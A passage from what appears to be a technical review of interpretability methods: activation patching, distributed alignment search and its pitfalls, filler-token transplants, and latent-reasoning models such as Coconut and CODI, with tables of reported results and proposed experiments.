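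For the first number, copying the 12 chosen positions produces 93% of the rise in rank, while copying the other 41 produces much less. For the second number, the 16 chosen positions produce 85%. If the transplants merely disturbed the model, copying 41 positions should have at least as much effect as copying 12. The comparison therefore largely rules out general disturbance as the explanation, and it shows that the lens finds positions that matter more to the answer.

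The figures of 93% and 85% depend on the metric. If we count full swaps, the chosen positions account for about 60% of the whole-filler effect for the first number (about 18 swaps out of 30) and 40% for the second (five out of 12). These percentages are rough because the counts are small, but a transplant of the whole filler may be better at overcoming the target's answer than one that leaves most of the original dots in place. The ranks for the separate groups also add up to more than the total (65 + 12 against 70), so they aren't shares of a fixed quantity.

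Brauer and colleagues repeated the test with stricter thresholds of 20% and 30%. These left fewer positions in each group and produced weaker effects, as expected if each number is spread over several dots.

### A donor with the same answer

Keeping carbon fixed prevents the experiment from determining whether the answer depends on the first number or on a sum already formed from it. The answer is 32 if the transplanted positions carry the finished sum from the donor run, but also if they carry iron's 26, because the answer position can then add carbon's 6.

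Thavarasa and Sukumar dealt with a similar ambiguity by choosing donors in which two possible contents point to different answers. Their models followed the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". The state at the last token might hold the truth of the condition or the word that the model is about to output. For a target where the number is greater than 5 and the answer is "dog", they used donors that included these two:

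| Donor | Condition | Donor's answer | Answer changed, layers 20–22 | Answer changed, layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped rule, large number | True, as in the target | cat | 0% | 99% |
| Swapped rule, small number | False | dog | 97–100% | 0% |

The figures are for Gemma-3-4B and also include patches from "cat" to "dog". At layers 20–22, a donor whose answer was "dog" changed the target's answer from "dog" to "cat". The state at those layers evidently carries the condition, which the target's own rule then converts into a word. At layer 23, the state carries the word. An ordinary donor, with the same rule as the target and a small number, would have changed the answer at both stages, so it could not have distinguished them.

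A similar donor for our question is osmium plus beryllium (76 + 4), because its answer is also 80. The experimenter would transplant only the positions where the lens finds the first number. The model should then answer 82 (osmium's 76 plus carbon's 6) if the answer position reads that number, and still answer 80 if it reads a finished sum. An answer of 82 would still not show whether the dots hold the number 76 or just the name "osmium".

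### Copying between types of filler

Baherwani and colleagues kept the question the same and changed the filler. They returned to the task of counting variables in code, on which animal names help Qwen3-235B more than Fibonacci numbers do. Over all 100 filler positions, they copied the residual stream from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, and compared the layers. They calculated recovery from accuracy:

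recovery = (patched − Fibonacci) / (animals − Fibonacci)

| Patched layer | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.40 |
| 70 | −0.13 |
| 80 | −0.07 |
| 90 | −0.06 |

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit of the better filler arises in early layers, but recovery at layer 0 would be high whichever layers did the useful computation. At layer 0, the state at a filler position holds little more than the token itself, so replacing the states at all 100 positions is nearly the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers in the prompt with animal names. The later layers then compute what they would have computed with animal names, and nearly all of the benefit has to return. The researchers' probe supports this reading, since it predicted the variable count at layer 0 no better than chance, which suggests that the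 count was not yet there to transplant. They also note that early activations may steer later computation without containing the useful intermediate results.

The decline after layer 30 is more informative. A patch at layer 60 cannot change what the answer position has already read from the filler in lower layers. Recovery is complete at layer 30 and gone by layer 70, so the model seems to read most of what it needs from the filler between those layers. The values above 1 and below 0 may not mean much. If the two fillers differ by ten points of accuracy, a recovery of −0.13 is a change of 1.3 points, which could easily be noise and only weakly supports the researchers' view that the animal states in late layers are harmful.

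Copying a single filler position was not enough. This could mean that the useful signal is spread over the whole span, or that the answer requires several particular positions together. Copying one Fibonacci position into the run with animal names would help show whether any single position is necessary.

A simpler experiment suggests that the early positions matter most. When the filler was 50 tokens of animal names followed by 50 of Fibonacci numbers, the model kept most of the benefit of animal names throughout. In the opposite order, it did worse than with Fibonacci numbers alone. The causal mask may partly explain this, because it lets the first half of the filler influence the second half but not the reverse.

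Both runs contain the same question, so these patches don't test whether the filler holds anything specific to that question. Testing this would require a donor run with the same filler and a different piece of code, as in the transplants on DeepSeek V3.

### When a position is last read

Patching a position at each layer in turn can show where later positions stop using information from it, because a patch at one layer affects only the layers above it. If a later position last reads the dot at layer 50, patching the dot just below layer 50 will change the answer, but patching it any higher won't.

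In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) used this method on Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers. They gave the model prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'." To end on the right word at the right length, the model has to keep track of how many words remain.

The researchers paired prompts that asked for the same final word but different sentence lengths, and kept only pairs in which the model's two sentences began with the same words. If the target prompt asked for 12 words and the donor for 10, they cut off the target's sentence after nine words and patched in the donor's activations at the token "-word", which follows the number in the prompt. If the patch makes the model treat the sentence as 10 words long, the logit of the requested final word, "telescope", should rise immediately.

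Patching began to have an effect at around layer 4, and the effect almost disappeared after layer 18. Before layer 4, the token "-word" does not yet contain the length, so a patch there doesn't transfer it. After layer 18, the length may still be present, but no later position uses it. A probe at layer 40 might therefore find the length at "-word" even though patching there would have almost no effect.

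The upper limit implied that some attention heads at layer 18 were reading the token, so the researchers measured how much each head carried from "-word" to the words of the sentence. Only three carried a noticeable amount. One was most active fairly early in the sentence, another became active around the middle, and the third peaked at the end. Their combined output rose steadily toward the end of the sentence, whatever its length.

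The same study has a close parallel to the dots. When a prompt contained two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third string would be about as long. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from a prompt with shorter strings. The model then ended the third string near the shorter length. A punctuation mark can thus hold a value that isn't written in the text, and the model uses that value later.

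Sweeps at two positions can show information moving between them. In the experiment with "dog" and "cat", patching the number in the question had the most effect at layers 14–15 of Gemma-3-4B, where it changed the answer in 83% and 75% of cases. By layer 20, it had no effect. Patching the last token had the most effect at layers 21–22. The model therefore finishes reading from the number's position between layers 15 and 20. Shortly after that, information at the last token about whether the condition is true determines the answer.

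In the invented example from the start, attention heads bring 74 and 6 to a dot at layer 25, the dot's column forms 80 by layer 45, and the answer position reads it at layer 50. A sweep with the iron question as donor would change the answer to 32 at every layer from 25 to 49. The result would be the same if the dot had received a finished 80 at layer 25 and only stored it. The first and last layers where the transplant changes the answer show when relevant information arrives at a position and when later positions last read it, but not what happens to it in between.

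The lower limit is also less certain than the upper one. After a patch at a single layer, the dot can recover some of the original information, so the patch looks weaker than it is. An experimenter could prevent this by splicing in the donor's KV cache at every layer from a chosen one upwards, then raising that starting layer step by step. The first starting layer at which the answer stops changing would mark the last read. Transplants of filler in DeepSeek V3 have so far covered all layers at once, so this method would add information about individual layers.

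## Telling computation from storage and copying

A transplant can succeed whether the dot adds 26 and 6 or receives a finished 32. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to change the addends at the dot as well as the sum, and find the layer at which the addends become the sum.

### A test for computing at a position

Suppose a result r depends on two operands, r = f(a, b), as 80 depends on 74 and 6. It is fair to say that a column computes r at layer L if four conditions hold:

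1. Below layer L, the experimenter can change a at that position without changing b, and b without changing a.
2. Changing one operand there gives the correctly recombined result. With 26 in place of 74, the result is 26 + 6 = 32.
3. From layer L on, the result itself is at the position, and replacing it changes the answer. Changing an operand there no longer does.
4. No earlier position already supplies the result.

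A dot that only stores or relays numbers fails at least one of these:

| What the dot does | Effect of changing one operand at the dot | Effect of changing the sum at the dot |
|---|---|---|
| Receives a finished 80 | None | Answer changes |
| Passes 74 and 6 on to the answer position | Recombined answer, at every layer until the answer position reads them | None, because the sum is never there |
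| Adds 74 and 6 | Recombined answer, but only below layer L | Answer changes, from layer L on |

Because of the causal mask, an experimenter can check condition 4 without searching every earlier column. Information that leaves a column can't return to it, because it would have to move left in the grid. Suppose the experimenter changes 74 to 26 at the dot at layer 24, and the sum in the same column at layer 45 changes from 80 to 32. Every path between those two cells stays inside the dot's column, so the addition happened in that column. If the finished sum had been copied from an earlier position, it would still be 80.

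Measuring just before and just after a single MLP is even better, because an MLP works on one position at a time and can't copy anything from another. If the operands can be changed separately just before the MLP, and the sum can be changed just after it but not before, the MLP formed the sum.

### Distributed alignment search

Conditions 1 and 3 require changing one value while leaving the rest of the state unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a method for finding directions in the model's activations that make this possible. The experimenter first writes a hypothetical algorithm, such as "look up a, look up b, add them". DAS then searches for a few directions that behave like one of the algorithm's variables.

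Let o be the target question, c the donor question, and hₒ and h_c the states at the chosen position and layer. DAS replaces the target's state by

h = hₒ + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀhₒ)

The k columns of the matrix R are perpendicular unit vectors, and Rᵀh gives the components of a state h along them. The formula replaces the target's components along these directions with the donor's and leaves the rest of the target's state unchanged. If k equals the full width of the residual stream, this is ordinary activation patching.

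To find R, DAS minimises the cross-entropy between the patched model's output and the answer that the algorithm gives after the same swap:

loss(R) = CrossEntropy(model on o with the donor's reading, algorithm on o with the donor's value)

Only R changes during training, and the model's weights stay fixed. A probe learns to predict the value, while DAS learns to make the swap work. Its score on new pairs of questions is the interchange intervention accuracy:

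IIA = (patched runs that give the algorithm's answer) / (all patched runs)

### Six months after August

The clearest application of such a test is in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?", and similar ones about weekdays, hours and plain sums. The model got 82% of the month questions right when the offset was at most 12. August is month 8, so one way to answer is to add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

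They ran DAS at the last token of the prompt, separately for the starting month, the offset and the resulting month. For example, the donor question might be what month is six months after October, and the target question what month is two months after April. Replacing only the target's starting month with the donor's should give December, two months after October, which answers neither question. This requirement is condition 2, and it is part of the training objective.

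At layer 18, they measured control after the attention heads had added their output and again after the MLP:

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The paper's main text gives slightly higher values than these figures, with the first two columns above 95% for months, weekdays and hours, and control of the result reaching 100%. Control of the starting month drops by about 80 points after the MLP. A probe might still find the month in the state at that point, because the MLP adds to the residual stream and need not remove anything. But changing the month there comes too late, because later layers use the sum.

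Plain addition fits the pattern less well, even though the mechanism is named after it. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two numbers are already more "fused" before this MLP. The search may also have been too narrow, since it allowed at most 16 directions for numbers from 1 to 100, and the best results used 15 or 16.

DAS can also find the right directions without establishing what they encode. On a month question, swapping in "February" has the same effect as swapping in "14", so the result column doesn't establish which one the state holds. To find out, the researchers took the result directions from a month question and inserted them into a plain sum. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the month question's total before its conversion to a month (counting answers exactly 100 too high, a side effect the researchers can only partly explain). Questions whose answer is March produced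 3 or 15, depending on the total, and never the name of a month. The state just after layer 18 therefore holds 14, and the model converts it to February later.

The same experiment showed where some of the model's mistakes occurred. In 63% of the questions the model got wrong, the patch revealed the correct total, such as 30 for 20 months after October. In these cases, the model had added correctly but then converted the total to the wrong month.

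### The neurons that add

A search for directions can find something the model doesn't rely on, so it helps to identify the parts that do the work. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in the layer-18 MLP whose output lies largely along the result directions. For a neuron that writes the vector d, they measured the share

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

and kept the 28 neurons with ω above 0.4 for plain addition, about 0.2% of that MLP. Setting these 28 to zero lowered accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. Setting all the others in the layer to zero lowered it only to 86%.

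The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A group with period T represents the sum as an angle,

θ = 2π(a + b) / T

so each group identifies the sum up to multiples of T. For 18 + 4, the period-2 group indicates an even number, and the period-10 group a number ending in 2. Together with the longer periods, this narrows the total down to 22. When the researchers removed only the two period-2 neurons, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

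Each neuron multiplies two readings of the incoming state. On the month, weekday and hour questions, one reading responds to the starting value and the other to the offset in about 17 of the 28 neurons. These neurons use both values and contribute to their sum, which is much more direct evidence of computation than a successful transplant.

### Did the last token copy the answer?

An appendix to the same paper reports a test of whether the model computes the answer at the last token or copies it there from an earlier one. The researchers swapped whole states instead of using DAS. In the weekday task, they took the last token's state at layer 15 from "two days after Monday" and put it into "five days after Thursday". In 81% of cases the model answered Saturday, which is two days after Thursday.

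So at layer 15, the last token carries the offset but not yet the starting day, and the model combines them in later layers. The model can't have used a finished answer from the donor's state, because the donor's own answer was Wednesday. The last token also can't have copied a finished answer from an earlier position after layer 15, because the earlier positions still belonged to the target question and would have supplied Tuesday. No later positions exist that could do the addition, so it must happen at the last token, above layer 15.

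Swaps at the weekday's own position worked until about layers 15–17. Feucht and colleagues infer that a head in layer 18 copies the day to the last token, where the MLP of the same layer adds it to the offset. This order also explains why swapping the whole state at the last token could not change the day alone, because the offset is already there when the day arrives. Changing only the day there requires DAS, which can swap part of the state.

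When the researchers patched weekday results into plain sums, the totals came out four too high, as if Monday were 5. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. This gap in understanding affects the interpretation of the values but not the evidence about where the model combines them.

### Finding where the ingredients arrive

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, studied three-digit addition in the closely related Llama-3-8B. Yan replaced either the last token's state or the states at all the other positions with those from a different sum, and counted how often the model gave the donor's answer:

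| State replaced after | Last token only | All other positions |
|---|---|---|
| Layers up to 16 | 0% | About 99% |
| Layers 17–32 | 100% | About 0% |

Switching off attention from layer 17 onwards reduced accuracy to about zero, while switching it off from layer 18 onwards left accuracy at 99.9% or higher. These results indicate that layer 17 is the last layer whose attention the model needs, although the paper's text places the boundary at layer 16.

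Yan calls this the "result-writing boundary". The swaps show that after layer 17 the last token holds all the information needed for the answer. But each swap replaced both numbers at once, so the last token might at that point hold either the finished sum or just the two numbers, which its own MLPs then add.

The study of months makes the second possibility quite plausible. Yan counts layers from 1 and Feucht and colleagues count from 0, so Yan's layer 17 is their layer 16. In the model Feucht and colleagues studied, the sum becomes controllable only after layer 18. If the two models work alike, the inputs to a plain sum arrive about two layers before the sum exists. This is only a guess, because the Llama versions and the prompts differ, but swapping one number at a time would test it.

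Yan later edited individual digits of the result at the last token, for example turning 423 into 453. This shows that the result is present in the upper layers, but it doesn't show which column formed it.

### When a patch uses a direction the model ignores

DAS can succeed by creating a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network. It takes a number x, turns it into three hidden values, and outputs x again:

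h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries x to the output. h₁ also equals x, but it doesn't affect the output. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is always zero. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected and h₂ dormant.

Now take x = 74 as the target and x = 26 as the donor, and patch along the direction that mixes the two irrelevant values, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The readings are 74/√2 and 26/√2, which differ by −48/√2. Adding that multiple of v to the target gives

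(74, 0, 74) + (−24, −24, 0) = (50, −24, 74)

and the output is 2·(−24) + 74 = 26. The patch works perfectly, but it never touches h₃. The ignored value h₁ supplies the information about the donor, and the dormant value h₂ supplies the influence on the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They used DAS to look for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first. The measure in the middle column is the share of the model's usual preference for the right name that the patch removes:

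| What they patched at layer 8, last token | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| One direction among the MLP's hidden values | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP's hidden values | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

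The MLP has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of its hidden dimensions have no effect on anything later. This gave DAS many disconnected directions to search, and it found a direction that worked even when the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream, which collects every update to a position, and checking the result with experiments that don't rely only on the final output.

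In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that removing the disconnected part would also rule out directions that everyone accepts. In the tiny network, the accepted direction is (0, 0, 1), and its part along the output weights (0, 2, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). If the target is 1 and the donor is 5, patching along that part gives 1.8 instead of 5.

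The objection is correct, and the example is stronger evidence against the control than this suggests. By the same calculation, the accepted direction keeps 20% of its effect and the illusory one keeps 40%. Rescaling the remaining parts to length one doesn't help, because both then have their full effect. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden values would exchange the roles of the two directions.

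The disagreement about GPT-2 is less serious. Wu and colleagues read an IIA of 4% as a failure to find anything in the MLP, and they reproduced the success in the residual stream, with an IIA of about 70%. Both groups therefore locate the information in the residual stream. Patching all the MLP's hidden values did nothing useful, which is good evidence that this MLP isn't part of the normal mechanism, although Makelov and colleagues are right that a component can matter without flipping answers by itself.

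In their reply, Wu and colleagues also criticise a separate experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on a single pair of facts. With one pair, DAS can learn to give the donor's answer, which doesn't show how the model retrieves facts. Wu and colleagues call for training on many pairs and testing on different ones.

The advice to use the residual stream is less reliable at a dot than at the last token. Everything that affects the answer has to pass through the last token's residual stream, but the answer position can bypass a dot by reading the question directly. A dot may hold a trace of "tungsten" that the model doesn't use, along with an inactive direction that would affect the answer position if activated. DAS could combine the two into a single direction that changes the answer when patched, even though the model doesn't normally use it. Transplanting the dot's whole state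 is a control for this. If that has no effect but patching a DAS direction does, the model probably doesn't use that direction.

### Alignment maps that are too flexible

DAS uses only linear directions, so it can miss a value that a model represents nonlinearly. A more general method transforms both states with any reversible function φ, swaps some of the transformed coordinates, and transforms back. This is too permissive, because Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on φ, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task.

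The proof assumes, among other things, that the set of possible inputs is countable, that no layer loses information about the input, and that for each output, every layer has a state that can produce it. Roughly, a flexible enough map φ can identify both questions from their states, compute the algorithm's answer, and output a state that makes the network produce that answer. φ then does the computation that the experimenter attributes to the model.

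Sutter and colleagues used small neural networks as φ on language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, with sentences in which the model has to choose a name. They reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear φ, IIA came close to 100% only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

These scores come from held-out test sentences, so testing on new examples alone doesn't solve this problem. Restricting φ helps, as does running the same search on an untrained copy of the model. But a restricted φ can miss control that a more flexible one would find. In one small network, control with straight directions fell in the third layer, but control with flexible maps did not. The 80-point fall in the month study might also be smaller with a more flexible map, so that result shows only that the month is no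 longer controllable along a few straight directions.

Each problem needs its own control:

| Possible problem | Control |
|---|---|
| The patch joins an ignored direction to a dormant one | Patch the whole state, and check which components write and read the direction |
| DAS has learned only "give the donor's answer" | Train on many pairs, and use donors whose own answer differs from the recombined one |
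| DAS has memorised particular operands | Test on operands that are absent from training |
| The map does the computation | Use few straight directions, and repeat the search on an untrained model |
| The directions hold a different variable with the same effect | Patch into a task where the two variables predict different answers |

The month study does well by these standards. It used the residual stream, at most 8 directions for months, and recombined answers. Whole-state swaps, patches between tasks and the neuron ablations all support the same account. Its weakest point is that it chose test pairs at random, so the same months and offsets occur in training and testing.

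### What the filler transplants leave undecided

The transplants on DeepSeek V3 show that question-specific information passes through the dots and that different groups of positions matter for the first and second number. These results only partly satisfy condition 1, because it requires both operands to be in the same column.

Condition 2 is untested because, in every pair that Brauer and colleagues used, the donor and target shared the rest of the arithmetic, so the recombined answer equaled the donor's own answer.

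The osmium-plus-beryllium donor proposed earlier would separate the two for questions about elements. For ages at death, the donor question could be Elizabeth I's age plus 50 (69 + 50 = 119), with the target question still Mozart's age plus 93. The answer should then move towards 162 (69 + 93) if the dots supply the age, and towards 119 if they supply a finished sum.

### The number 74 or the word "tungsten"?

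The logit lens reveals both atomic numbers and element names at the filler, and transplanting the whole state moves both, so the model could be using either at the answer position.

Another of Brauer's tasks requires the model to retrieve the name of an element or capital city that isn't in the prompt. One question, for example, asks for the third letter of the element with atomic number 74. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 61% to 70%. On correct answers, the name of the element or city was among the top two text tokens decoded from the filler 66.9% of the time. In those cases the filler contains something the model has retrieved, but this doesn't show that the model retrieved it at the filler or that the answer position uses it.

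A donor question that uses a different property of an element would help show whether the answer position reads a finished value or only the element's name. An example is "What is the number of letters in iron plus the atomic number of carbon?" Iron has four letters, so the answer is 10. Suppose an experimenter transplants this donor's first-number dots into the tungsten question. If the answer position reads the finished value 4, the model should answer 4 + 6 = 10. If it reads only the name "iron", the model should answer 26 + 6 = 32, because the tungsten question still requires an atomic number.

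The same donor can also distinguish retrieval at the dots from copying. The experimenter would replace the column over "tungsten" with the donor's column over "iron", then let all the later positions run again. The combination of the two experiments points to a place:

| Answer after replacing the word's column | Answer after replacing the dots | Where the model probably retrieves the number |
|---|---|---|
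| 10 | 10 | At the word, with a copy at the dots |
| 32 | 10 | At the dots |
| 32 | 32 | At the answer position |

An answer of 10 is harder to interpret than an answer of 32. "The number of letters in" comes before "iron", so the column over "iron" may carry that request along with the name, and a later position could then count the letters. Donors that state a number outright would help, because they contain no name to look up. The two questions would also need to be the same length.

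Blocking the dots' attention to the question would not replace this experiment, because it would remove both a copied number and a name needed for retrieval.

### Addition at the dots or at the answer position?

For two-element questions, the logit-lens readouts suggest that the model adds the numbers at the answer position. However, for some correct answers the sum also appeared at the filler dots, so the model may be adding there.

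Brauer and colleagues ran both prompts to the end, spliced the donor's keys and values into the target's cache, and only then decoded the answer. Positions outside the splice therefore kept what they had computed for the target question. When splicing the 12 positions that carried the first number produced most of the effect, the answer position must have read them directly, because later dots could no longer read them and form a new sum.

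If one of those positions held a finished sum, transplanting it would change the answer both when the first element differs and when the second does. The positions outside each group had little effect, so an influential stored sum would have to be at a position in both groups. The published results don't separate these shared positions from the rest, but existing methods could do so by transplanting the shared positions alone, then all the others. If the unshared positions produce most of the effect, the model is probably retrieving the two numbers separately and adding them at the answer position.

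The shared positions are also the best candidates for addition at a dot, because both operands have to reach the same column. The full test would be to run DAS there before and after each MLP to look for a layer where control passes from the two numbers to their sum, then change one number below that layer and check the sum above it. The model should also recompute the later dots after each change, since the original splice would miss a sum that forms at one dot from a number stored at another.

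The systems of equations allow a sharper experiment, because each step can give a different prediction. In the earlier example, bec = 50, cad = 2bec − 21, and the question asks for 2cad − 29, so the answer is 129. Suppose the donor has bec = 40 and cad = 3bec − 10, and asks for 3cad − 5. Its steps are 40, 120, 110, 330 and 325. If the dots supply one of these numbers and the answer position completes the rest with the target's equations, the results would be:

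| What the answer position takes from the dots | Remaining steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2×40 − 21 = 59, then 2×59 − 29 | 89 |
| 120 | 120 − 21 = 99, then 2×99 − 29 | 169 |
| 110 | 2×110 − 29 | 191 |
| 330 | 330 − 29 | 301 |
| 325 | None | 325 |

In the published transplants on this task, many answers were not the answer to either question. With donors like this one, an experimenter could check whether such answers match a particular step. If many of them were 191, that would mean the answer position takes the donor's value of cad from the dots and finishes the calculation itself. To tell whether the dots computed that value or copied it from the column where the prompt defines cad, the experimenter would still have to change bec at the dots and check whether cad changes with it.

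## Applying the tests to trained latent tokens and written reasoning

Fixed filler tokens, such as dots, give a model more positions to compute at, but they don't increase the number of steps it can carry out in sequence. Some researchers instead train models to reason in latent tokens, where the model passes a vector forward instead of a word. Latent tokens are as unreadable as dots, but they do allow more sequential steps, and training encourages the model to use them.

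### How latent tokens add depth

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. The model then feeds the vector from the top of the current column into the bottom of the next one, without choosing a word. Hao and colleagues call these vectors continuous thoughts.

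Dots, written words and thoughts differ in what enters at the bottom of column t:

| Token | Input to column t |
|---|---|
| Typed-in dot | e("."), the same every time |
| Written reasoning | e(w), where w is the word the model picks from h(L, t−1) |
| Continuous thought | h(L, t−1) itself |

Here e(w) is the vector that represents the word w, and L is the last layer. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, points out that picking a word discards whatever else the last layer's vector represented, such as other plausible next steps.

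With n latent thoughts, information can pass through all L layers, return to the first layer and pass through them again, so the longest possible chain grows from L steps to (n + 1) · L. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so six thoughts allow a chain of 84 steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) defines Coconut as this kind of recursion. If one column produced tungsten's atomic number, 74, only at layer 40, the next column could have it from its first layer onwards.

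Each thought begins as a copy of the state before it, so a probe that finds 74 at the bottom of a thought's column has found a value copied from that state. Blocking a thought's attention to the question also doesn't stop information about the question from reaching it through its input.

Coconut's training starts with ordinary written reasoning. Each later stage replaces one more written step with one or two thoughts, starting from the beginning, until no written steps remain. The loss covers only the text after the thoughts, so the training doesn't specify what a thought should contain.

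Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the stages with a single round of training, in which one model plays two roles:

1. As the teacher, it learns to write out the reasoning and the answer.
2. As the student, it produces six latent tokens and learns to give the answer straight after them.
3. At the colon in "The answer is:", the training pulls the student's state towards the teacher's in every layer.

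The loss is a weighted sum of the three parts, where M is the number of layers:

loss = α · teacher + β · student + γ · (1/M) Σ |h_teacher(ℓ) − h_student(ℓ)|

Training treats the teacher's state as a constant, so only the student's state changes. The teacher's text omits the last reasoning step because otherwise the teacher could copy the result from that step instead of working it out by the colon. Including the step lowered GPT-2's accuracy on grade-school word problems from 43.7% to 31.7%, and removing the third part of the loss lowered it to 24.5%. At its best, CODI almost matched the 44.1% of a GPT-2 trained to write out its reasoning.

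Shen and colleagues also applied the output layer to the latent tokens. On problems the model got right, the top five tokens matched the expected intermediate results 97.1% of the time when there was one result and 75.0% when there were three. This supports only the claim that the results are decodable. Small whole numbers recur across such problems, so it would help to know how often the tokens match the results of a different problem.

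### Does the feedback improve answers?

Hao and colleagues ran a useful control. They replaced the thoughts with pause tokens, which are a kind of filler the model trains with, and kept the staged training the same. They compared accuracy on word problems (GSM8k) and on ProsQA, a task of their own in which the model has to find a path through statements such as "Every yumpus is a rempus":

| How they trained GPT-2 | GSM8k | ProsQA |
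|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Answers only, with pause tokens | 16.4% | 75.9% |
| Stages, with no extra tokens | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Stages, with pause tokens | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Stages, with thoughts | 34.1% | 97.0% |

On the word problems, the model scores ten points higher with thoughts than with pause tokens in the same number of positions, which is good evidence that it needs the feedback for these problems. On ProsQA, nearly all of the gain comes from the stages rather than the thoughts.

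That weakens the paper's best-known claim, that thoughts let the model search several paths at once. The evidence comes from ProsQA. When the researchers made the model continue in words after one thought, it spread its probability over several next steps, and the most probable step after two thoughts did not always follow from the most probable step after one. So a thought can keep several options open. But a model without any thoughts solves 95.5% of these problems, so the search may not depend on them.

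### Swapping latent tokens between questions

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, argue that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders. They trained four models with seven to eight billion parameters on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, and then gave them MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They exchanged the five latent tokens of one question with those of another, and did the same with written reasoning:

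| Model | Written: accuracy before and after | Written: answers changed | Latent: accuracy before and after | Latent: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

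Replacing a question's latent tokens with those from another question changes between 8% and 23% of answers, so the tokens have some influence. But about as many answers improve as get worse, so the models evidently don't need a question's own latent tokens to answer it.

I would not generalise this to latent reasoning as such, and the training task is the main reason.

GPT-2 hardly needs thoughts to solve ProntoQA. In Hao's experiments, it solved 93.8% of the problems after training on answers only, and 99.9% after staged training with no extra tokens. MMLU mostly tests recall. A better test would swap thoughts on the word problems, where the pause-token control shows that they matter.

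The comparison with written reasoning is also limited, because reasoning swapped in from another question may name that question's answer. A model that simply followed it would be right about 25% of the time with four options, and two of the models score close to that. So the swap shows that models causally use the written text, but not that they computed anything at its positions.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained probes to detect a concept, such as a harmful instruction, and then made the smallest change to a token's state that lowered the probe's confidence. On harmful requests, changing the written reasoning had the intended effect on the output in 50% of cases for Llama 3 and 58% for Llama 2, compared with 5% and 0% for changing the latent tokens. For Qwen, the rates were close, at 12% for written reasoning and 10% for latent tokens. Written reasoning usually has far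 more tokens than the five latent ones, so the intervention can change the model's state at more positions. Harmfulness also isn't a step in a calculation, so the result is weak evidence about whether latent tokens hold such steps.

The paper also tests whether Coconut models learn shortcuts. After Coconut training on questions where C was the right option about 75% of the time, about 70% of Llama 3's errors on a balanced test were C, compared with roughly 30% after ordinary training. In a second test, the researchers took training questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and added a passage to each that hinted at the right answer. Accuracy on test questions was close to 100% when the passage hinted at the right answer, 13% with no passage, and almost zero when it hinted at a wrong one.

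Training data this skewed would probably mislead any model. The researchers attribute the errors to the latent tokens because errors that followed the hint rose from 20% after the first epoch, which used only written reasoning, to nearly 100% from the second epoch on. But the later epochs also gave the model more training on the hints. Without a model trained just as long on written reasoning alone, the shortcut tests are not evidence for or against any of the four claims.

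### Following a value through six latent tokens

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer transformer with CODI on a task whose intermediate values are known exactly. The model reads a list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and has to compute

s₁ = x₁, and then sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, s₂ is 55, which becomes 5, and the answer s₃ is 21. A correct calculation has to go through s₂.

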